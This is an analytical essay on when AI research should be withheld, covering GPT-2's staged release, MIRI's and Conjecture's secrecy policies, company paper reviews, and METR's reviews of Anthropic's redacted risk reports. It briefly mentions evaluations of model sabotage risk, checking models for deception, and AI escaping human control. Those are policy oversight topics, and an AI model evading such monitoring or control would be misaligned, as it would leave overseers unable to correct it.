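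The most practical objection was that most academics had no better access to the larger models than the general public, so they couldn't check OpenAI's claims or develop defences. Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, put the cost of reproducing the model at about $100,000 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people who might defend against it could not. Howard still valued the months of warning that withholding would give, and ended undecided.

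### The case for withholding it

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about short fake comments than long fake articles. Companies and governments already faked public support online, but they had to choose between copying one message, which is easy to spot, and paying people to write many. GPT-2 could write any number of different comments, and because they were short, it wouldn't have to stay consistent for long.

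Zelikman accepted that somebody would probably publish an equivalent model within months, and that rich attackers could build their own. The stronger part of the defence was that researchers needed to practise arguing about publication on "lower-consequence examples" before a more dangerous model forced them to decide in a hurry. This argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, but for the same reason it could justify withholding almost anything once. It works best for a short delay with a known end. Zhang suggested something similar, saying that OpenAI should commit to a specific release date if it really thought the model dangerous.

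### The replications

Other groups began to reproduce GPT-2 within months, and they made different choices about release.

In May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version from the public but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked these researchers with a Google search. He thought keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger. The team had adapted Grover to detect its own output, and released the largest version in September.

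In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, said he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. OpenAI's policy head called him and explained the risks in more detail, but he still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of highly advanced AI, then argued instead that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that developers of later systems would need time to check them and the field should get used to allowing that time. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It turned out to be weaker than even the small model OpenAI had already published, so his decision was mostly symbolic.

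On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By standard measures it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. They used about $500,000 of free computing from Google, but one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen topic or style.

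Google had a commercial reason to help people replicate GPT-2, because the model was easiest to train on Google's chips and each replication was an advertisement for them. NVIDIA, a rival chip maker, published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on its hardware but did not release the trained model. OpenAI's plan therefore depended on companies that profited when other people trained such models.

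Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the fake-news risk was overstated but held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. But a single release gives everyone access, so withholding works only if every group that can reproduce the model holds back. If there are ten such groups and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

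Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly nine months. From 22 August, people could download the Brown model instead, so the last eleven weeks of withholding probably prevented little misuse.

### How much time withholding buys

GPT-2 was relatively easy to copy because its methods were already public and the training was affordable. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took over 100 times as much computing to train. A researcher who later traced how similar models spread estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, the volunteer group EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model about two months sooner (90% interval of one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B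 about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). The researcher also estimated that the lack of a suitable dataset and the code to process it had delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks (one to ten weeks).

These are one person's informed guesses about events that never happened, and the intervals are wide. They suggest that withholding code slows small groups more than large companies, which have skilled engineers and code of their own. That is a problem if the most feared attackers are governments. Openly published models of GPT-3's class took about two years to appear, a much longer gap than these figures. The cost of training and the shortage of people who could do it probably account for much of that delay.

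Withholding also fails if the material leaks. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

In February 2020, three months after the last stage of GPT-2's release, Microsoft announced a model over ten times its size, and people can now download far more capable models than the one OpenAI held back. The original fears now look exaggerated, though OpenAI said at the time, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The better criticism is that OpenAI didn't say what would show the decision to be wrong.

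### GPT-2 as a decision procedure

OpenAI did several things well. It announced what it was withholding, gave its reasons, set a date for a public review and held the review within a week of that date. It also published findings that made its releases look riskier. Few laboratories had done any of this before.

But the default changed between February and August. In February OpenAI withheld the full model with no commitment to release it, so release still had to be justified. By August it planned to release the model unless something went wrong, which moved the burden of proof to anyone who feared misuse. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this change, but it never acknowledged that the default had changed. Its criteria for release were also too loose to bind it. In May, for example, it could have said that it would publish the full model on 5 November unless investigators found a real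 campaign using the smaller models, or readers rated the smaller models' text as highly as genuine news.

OpenAI also made every decision itself, from choosing the partners and approving their projects to judging what their results meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. Such a board would have answered some of the academics' complaints, but it could not have checked OpenAI's judgement without the added power to delay a release.

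Salesforce consulted outsiders before releasing CTRL, and wrote that experts at the Partnership on AI had reviewed the model. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had signed confidentiality agreements, supplied a list of questions and made no recommendation. Salesforce answered the questions privately, and when Shevlane asked to see the answers, the company said they were confidential.

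## Secrecy by default at two alignment organisations

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because people might misuse the finished model. Some AI alignment researchers have instead withheld ideas, because they fear that an idea for making AI safe could also help other developers make it more powerful before anyone knows how to control it.

Because of this fear, two organisations made secrecy their default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began withholding most of its research by default in 2018. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, adopted a similar policy in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had decided as a student not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

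### How safety research can make AI more powerful

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains the problem with two comparisons. One is interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, it gives the square root of a number between 4 and 9 as between 2 and 3. The bounds show how large the error could be, but the method doesn't make computers any faster. If alignment research leads to ideas like that, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

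The other comparison is to probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. An alignment idea of this kind could open up new ways to build powerful AI years later.

MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea a researcher had found, so it favoured delaying release, possibly for a very long time. Publishing is less risky if powerful AI is close, because new theory would then have little time to influence how companies build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close powerful AI was, and the organisation didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

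Reviewers would struggle to name a specific harm from such an idea, because nobody can say who would use it or what they would build. If they could withhold research only after naming one, they would have to release almost all of MIRI's work. MIRI's default of secrecy avoids that, but it also leaves researchers who want to publish with no specific claim to rebut.

### MIRI's policy

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

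Much of MIRI's case for secrecy was about productivity rather than danger. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid thinking about whole areas because they hadn't yet worked out whether ideas there could speed up AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could wait until they had an idea to judge its risks.

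They would also spend less time explaining half-finished work. MIRI compared its results to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday. Most scientists could skip those and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense the theory into a few equations.

The evidence that secrecy helped is weak. It consists mainly of researchers' own reports, and retreats can be productive for reasons other than secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) acknowledges that much of the energy of research retreats probably comes from their novelty and short length.

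MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers, raising money and getting feedback from outsiders would become harder, and other groups would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights. MIRI planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about slowing other groups, but it expected to face the remaining drawbacks in full. It also accepted that if it released a result late, others would have less time to build on it and might waste effort rediscovering it.

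Even so, MIRI predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its own research overall. The announcement didn't name a decision-maker or a date for reviewing old secrets, and it gave no way to check whether the speed-up had happened.

A MIRI staff member later described a looser rule than the one MIRI had announced. If everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without much bureaucracy. On this account, a team that agreed didn't need to name a specific benefit. The aim was to protect researchers from pressure to decide too early, not to override their considered judgement. The staff member also warned that machine-learning researchers have many incentives to publish and may conclude too quickly that a result is safe.

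MIRI also kept some secrets from its own staff. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalls being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. One reader thought this made no sense among people who already understood the dangers. Another suggested that some researchers preferred to say nothing because it was simpler than remembering what they were allowed to say, but a third replied that the secrecy was compulsory.

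The researcher left before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, so the account doesn't show how that policy worked. But secrecy between colleagues would undo one of the benefits MIRI hoped for, which was that staff could share ideas with each other before anyone had judged the risks.

### Conjecture's policy, step by step

In July 2022 Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, partly so that others could hold the company to it. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It explicitly excludes information that would only hurt the company's reputation. This exclusion helps prevent the company from using safety as a pretext for hiding embarrassing information, although Conjecture itself decides what the policy covers.

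Most of the examples are obvious, such as code or theories that make it faster to train AI models. But staff also mustn't let outsiders know that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a faster training technique that somebody else has published. Conjecture feared that its interest would draw attention to the technique.

Each project has one of three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a *secret* project. Members of named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation, may know about a *private* one. Anyone may know about a *public* one. The process works as follows:

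1. The project's leader meets the "infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project. They discuss what the project covers, what people have already written about it, who knows about it and who should know. Then they choose a level.
2. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator normally accepts. To refuse, the coordinator has to show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. Any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably" lead to more capable AI should start as a secret.
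3. A member who wants to let someone else in on a secret asks the project's leader and gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection, and can also turn down a person whom everyone else accepts.
4. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator must agree.
5. To make a private project public, all its members must agree, so each of them has a veto. They must also consult trusted outsiders and win approval from a "strong majority" of them.

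"Conceivably" is an extremely low standard of proof. Under the threshold formula, it makes sense only if the harm from release is enormous compared with the loss from withholding harmless work. Conjecture did think a leak could be catastrophic. But alignment research is supposed to help prevent the same catastrophe, so withholding it may also be very harmful.

If a project is already private or public, the burden of proof reverses, and anyone who wants to make it secret has to convince the coordinator and usually the project's leader too. An idea that comes up in an existing public project can therefore stay public, even though a similar idea in a new project would start as secret.

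The policy's most unusual feature is that it gives outside advisers real power over the company's decisions. In 2022 Conjecture was still recruiting these advisers and listed four candidates, including MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The candidates already worried about AGI, so they could probably judge the danger well, but they might not give much weight to the benefits that other scientists would lose.

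One reader pointed out that the policy describes a process but, apart from a few examples, doesn't help anyone decide whether an idea is dangerous. Another worried that a busy coordinator would hold up every project, and that a team might wait months to consult a colleague who could have sped up its work at the start.

### The coordinator as judge

Leahy was both the coordinator and the chief executive. If someone leaked a secret, he would decide whether the leak was deliberate, which meant immediate dismissal, or accidental, which Conjecture treated leniently. He could decide alone, but everyone who shared the secret could see how he reached his verdict. Conjecture thought he would be careful because his reputation was at stake.

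If Leahy himself came under suspicion, the next person in the company's line of succession would judge him. That colleague's career would depend partly on Leahy. Conjecture said it might bring in outside reviewers for such a case, but didn't promise to.

These rules deal with a coordinator who leaks too much, but they offer no appeal to someone who thinks the coordinator is keeping too much secret. A chief executive might keep a project secret to protect a commercial advantage, and staff who suspected this couldn't discuss the project with anyone outside the list.

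Conjecture also promised to review the policy every quarter. All staff would discuss what had gone well or badly, and project leaders would check that their lists were up to date. This is more reassessment than MIRI offered, but it covers only the rules and the lists, and doesn't require anyone to reconsider whether old secrets should stay secret.

Such a review might be difficult anyway, because staff were supposed to share secret and private information aloud rather than in writing wherever possible. This makes accidental leaks less likely but leaves later reviewers with fewer records of why a project became secret.

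### How quickly secrets leak

Conjecture justified its short lists with some arithmetic. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability r, and people leak independently of each other, then n people all keep them with probability rⁿ. For 30 people this gives:

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, it is more likely than not to survive only if 13 or fewer people know it. Time also matters, as Conjecture noted. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that 30 people keep it for five years is about 22%.

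The calculation is rough. People in one company share habits and software, so they don't leak independently, and many leaks reach nobody who could use the information. But it's a good argument for telling few people.

It also weakens the case for keeping widely shared secrets at all. The earlier 2% threshold was for a harm 50 times the loss from withholding harmless work, and for withholding that prevents all of that harm. If 30 people know the secret, each with a 95% chance of keeping it, and a leak is as bad as publication, withholding prevents only 21% of the expected harm and the threshold rises to about 9%.

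Short lists have drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. Conjecture itself wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that their whole value comes from being shared. Secrecy is also hard on people. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants whose friends were mainly their colleagues, and much of their conversation was about work. The company recognised that lonely or stressed employees are more likely to leak. It considered giving them some non-secret work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but guaranteed neither.

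### Whether to publish interpretability research

The sharpest debate about these defaults concerned *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability could let people check whether a model is deceiving them, but it may also help engineers improve the model.

In 2023 two alignment researchers proposed that authors decide case by case whether to publish, by comparing how much a result would help alignment with how much it would help make AI more capable. Under their proposal, authors would first show a result that could greatly advance capabilities only to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish other results widely. A basic discovery about how neural networks work would need the most care, a method for detecting whether a model represents some concept would need less, and one more example of a known mechanism would need very little. The researchers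 advised authors who were in doubt to be cautious and ask someone more senior.

The test is easy to apply to minor results but much harder for major ones. Its proposers suspected that the more an interpretability tool helps safety, the more it also helps capabilities, so the benefit and harm being compared grow together. They also thought that a few discoveries would do most of the good and most of the harm. If so, a group that has published several small results without trouble has learned little about whether to publish a big one.

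One critic replied that publishing is plainly good because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. If 100 people worked on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, a paper that saved each field ten person-years would save interpretability a tenth of a year's work but capabilities only a thousandth.

Another researcher drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that capabilities research is easier and has more people in it, so its researchers will find more uses for any discovery. If the paper saves every researcher in both fields 1% of their time, the smaller field gains no more, proportionally, than the larger one. The dispute therefore depends on whether a typical result saves a fixed amount of work or helps everyone who reads it. A third person pointed out that another way to make AI more capable may add little if many already exist, while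 alignment researchers may badly need any method that works.

Some people thought the two kinds of progress couldn't be separated at all. One compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. On this view, interpretability research had been harmless only because it wasn't yet very good. If researchers could understand a Go-playing program well enough to rewrite it by hand, they could probably build much stronger AI.

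Supporters of openness answered that interpretability depends on practical tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. One supporter would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everyone who built a model could easily look inside it. Improvement through wide use seems the best argument for publishing tools, though it applies less to a theoretical insight, which one person can use alone.

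Nate Soares, who led MIRI, would have preferred a large research community that shared everything internally and nothing with the outside world. A supporter of closed research had no ready answer when asked how this could work beyond a single organisation. One suggestion was a private archive whose readers would sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without the authors' permission. Conjecture's arithmetic suggests a large community wouldn't keep its secrets for long.

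Others argued that researchers should make the decision before starting a project, and should usually work on something else if it would be harmful to publish. This avoids many leaks and arguments, but it requires the foresight that MIRI thought researchers lack.

### H3 as a test case

In December 2022 a research team presented H3, a new design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so the computing it needs grows with the square of the text's length. In H3 it grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the length. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computing, while H3 needs only about 167 times as much.

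H3's designers said Anthropic's interpretability research had inspired them. Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a model that spot a pattern earlier in the text and continue it. Hyena, a later design, built on H3 and drew on the same research. This showed that published safety research could influence people trying to make AI more capable.

It didn't show that the influence mattered much, since H3's designers might have reached a similar design without Anthropic's paper. One of the researchers behind the case-by-case test said in 2023 that, as far as he knew, no advance that people credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model. He thought this was weak evidence of safety. Very few ideas for new designs succeed, so a few failures are to be expected, and a single success could have a large effect. It was also early to judge, given MIRI's warning that an insight's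 consequences may take five or ten years to appear.

A fair test would also count the benefits, and critics said interpretability had produced just as few methods for alignment. They could name only a handful, such as steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. One critic concluded that researchers should study narrow questions, such as how a model represents values, because those results are less likely to help people who only want more powerful AI.

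### EleutherAI's case for release

Before Conjecture, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, the volunteer group that set out to build and release a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI also considered AI safety one of the most important problems in the world, but gave three reasons for releasing such a model.

EleutherAI's main reason for releasing large models was that safety researchers without much money needed them to study. Interpretability researchers in particular need the model itself, and some abilities appear only in larger models. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size wouldn't end the world.

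EleutherAI also thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple method worked if a developer spent enough on it. Well-funded groups could then build similar models, and several already had. If the most dangerous 1% of users would cause nearly all the harm, as EleutherAI expected, withholding another copy would do little to stop them. These percentages are guesses, but the point about marginal risk is sound.

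Finally, EleutherAI argued that delaying language models wouldn't protect public debate from manipulation, because people could already manipulate it cheaply in other ways. It said society needed to study such attacks and develop defences.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. It didn't say at what size between those two it would stop releasing models.

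EleutherAI's position is closer to Conjecture's than it looks, because both assumed that the most dangerous information is often the news that something works. EleutherAI wrote of GPT-3, "The only secret was that it was possible," and Conjecture told its staff not to reveal even an interest in certain techniques. Once people know that something works, withholding a copy achieves little, but before then it may be worth keeping quiet.

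### What became of the two policies

In December 2020, two years after announcing its policy, MIRI reported that its main non-public research project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. MIRI gave up on the project partly because the work was moving too slowly. It still withheld most of its other research by default.

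MIRI predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed up its work, but the 2020 update didn't revisit the prediction. The project's failure doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because the work might have gone even more slowly in public. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, but nobody can tell because they had no chance to examine it.

Fundraising seems to have gone better than MIRI feared, at least at first. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone. An organisation with a few large donors who trust it can stay funded while showing the public very little.

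Smaller donors have less information. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and spending. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested that MIRI at least give the hours they took and say whether they were still running. An employee replied that MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default policy for fear of speeding up AI, but that this fear did not explain the lack of a full list. MIRI wanted donors who would fund unusual experiments without a detailed justification of each one.

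The same employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents a clear success, and MIRI had published much of that work. The later project was also more speculative, so the comparison doesn't show that openness made the difference.

In 2018, MIRI said it was aiming only at research progress, not at influencing others. By the end of 2024, it believed that alignment research had gone far too slowly and that a catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended the development of the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024). It had shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public. It still supported some alignment research, but secrecy had become much less central to its plans.

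Conjecture's website still carries a later version of its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) under the original date of July 2022. This version still requires outside approval but no longer lists candidates for the role, so a reader can't tell who would have to approve a release. In the first version, Conjecture also promised to write better guidelines for choosing a project's level after a few months' trial. The later version contains neither the promise nor the guidelines. It's unclear whether Conjecture still follows the policy.

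Neither organisation appears to have published an assessment of the harms or benefits of its secrecy. When Conjecture announced its policy, one reader asked for a report after six months, but recognised that the report might leak something. Conjecture could have published totals, such as how many projects started as secrets, how many it later opened and how long that took. But under its rules, people who don't need to know ideally shouldn't even learn how many secret projects exist.

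## How AI companies review their own papers

MIRI expected secrecy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, but secrecy can be profitable for a company that sells AI, because a paper that explains how a model works also helps competitors copy it. When such a company reviews a paper, it may consider its lead over rivals and its reputation as well as the risk of misuse.

### How a paper leaves Google

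Google described part of its process in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* (2019). It said it generally shares its research, but only after reviewing how people might abuse it. Reviewers would ask how easily someone could misuse the work, whether people outside Google were close to the same result, and whether anyone could detect or block the misuse. If nobody could, Google might hold the work back until there was a fix. This is close to a default of release, and all the reasons Google gave for withholding research concern harm to other people.

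Google's review also served other purposes, as a dispute in December 2020 showed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and biases. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her colleagues had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He said a team from several departments had found that the paper ignored too much relevant research. Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru left during the dispute; Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

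Later that month, Reuters reported on internal documents about a further review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A manager had also told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", although tone was not on Google's 2019 list of factors.

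### DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Márquez and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describe the delayed papers as work on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" or sensitive. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some staff could not publish certain papers at all.

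DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes would help researchers who were frustrated at spending time on work the company would not approve. This is a reasonable point, since researchers would rather learn early that their work will be refused.

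But the rules also moved the burden of proof from the reviewer to the researcher. Under the 2019 statement, a reviewer had to point to a risk of abuse to stop a paper. The reported rules require the researcher to persuade several colleagues that the paper is worth publishing, and a "strategic" paper has to wait even if nobody can think of a way to misuse it.

Google had a commercial reason to make this change. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company publishing such a paper now. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, so an embargo aimed at generative AI might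 not have covered it, which makes the transformer a better example of what other researchers could lose.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The changes affect what DeepMind's scientists work on and do not loosen the rules on what they can publish.

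### When every reason favours silence

DeepMind also held back research that made Google's models look weak and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to the scientists' accounts in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper showing that Google's model performs worse than a rival's is unlikely to help an attacker, so the most likely reason for withholding it is to protect the company's reputation.

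The paper on OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to interpret. Publishing it could have helped people attack ChatGPT, which is a safety reason to wait. An employee told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had instead worried about seeming to retaliate against a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said its researchers must first give the affected company a chance to fix them. The fact that the paper hadn't come out was not enough to show which account was right.

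The pretext problem is that a company can cite safety to withhold harmless papers that would help rivals or embarrass it. Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year, five of them dangerous. If it withholds only those five, outsiders can infer that any withheld paper is dangerous. If it also withholds 20 harmless papers, only a fifth of the withheld papers are dangerous and outsiders can't tell which, so the company's honest warnings become less believable.

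Crootof answers that companies can disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, while keeping the details secret. Others can then compare the danger with the commercial benefit of secrecy, and publicly criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test".

This would expose the worst excuses. It works less well when a company has good safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, because the company can truthfully give the safety reason and leave out the commercial one. Its managers may not know whether they would have published the paper if it had been worthless to competitors. A long record of decisions is more informative, especially where safety and commercial reasons conflict. If a company regularly publishes harmless results that embarrass it, people have more reason to believe it when it says another result is dangerous.

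### OpenAI's economic research

Such conflicts are easier to spot in economic research, since it rarely helps an attacker. In December 2025, *Wired* cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

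An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's work, saying the team conducts rigorous analysis that helps the company, policymakers and the public understand how AI is shaping the economy. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution and, because it puts AI into the world, should build solutions as well as raise problems.

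Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more work on solutions, but a weak one for delaying a finished study. Workers and governments could use a forecast of job losses even if OpenAI had no remedy. But *Wired*'s report does not establish that OpenAI suppressed a sound paper, because companies also turn down weak studies and outsiders haven't seen the drafts. OpenAI was also still publishing economic research. In September 2025 it released a large study, co-written by Cunningham, of how people use ChatGPT.

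Selective publication can mislead people even if every published paper is honest. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 equally good studies, of which ten find that AI helps workers and ten find that it hurts them. If the company publishes nine favourable studies and four unfavourable ones, 69% of the published studies are favourable.

A company could prevent this by publicly registering each study before it knows the result and promising to publish the findings whatever they are. Outsiders could then count the studies that never appeared. This would work well for economic research but not for a search for new attack methods, where the decision to publish should depend on what the researchers find.

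### An outsider who reads the evidence

A company can also show withheld material to an outsider it trusts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has read such material at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

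Early in 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, with some passages removed. METR (2026) read the unredacted version, assessed the redactions against four criteria and, in a review dated March, checked the reason Anthropic had given for each of five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR thought these labels were appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. It concluded that publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

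This tests directly for pretext, and Anthropic did well. But a reviewer can apply the test only to marked redactions. Another Anthropic report from that period had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

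Later that year, METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, from August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

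Outsiders could have found the problem only by seeing how close the private estimate was to two, because the public wording was consistent with that estimate. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

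### METR's redacted assessment

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 alongside a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had analysed the company's internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

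METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing what it removed as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

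Anthropic's reason for the redactions fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help a careless developer build dangerous models sooner. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. However, Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion, which counts against the idea that it was only protecting its image.

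METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This lets readers see how much of the argument is missing, though they still can't check it. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take the finding on trust.

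METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Other experts might have read the evidence differently, which makes it harder to trust the judgement of one outside group. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general version of this point in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor therefore has no agreed standard to apply, and the field can't develop one if it has to rely on judgements whose basis is secret.

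A subpoena could let more people see the evidence. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but he wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then question METR's reading, and rival companies wouldn't learn the details unless someone leaked them.

### Publication terms for evaluators inside the companies

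In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Their publication terms differ somewhat:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group publishes independently |
| What the company can change | It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | It can redact confidential information and request delays |
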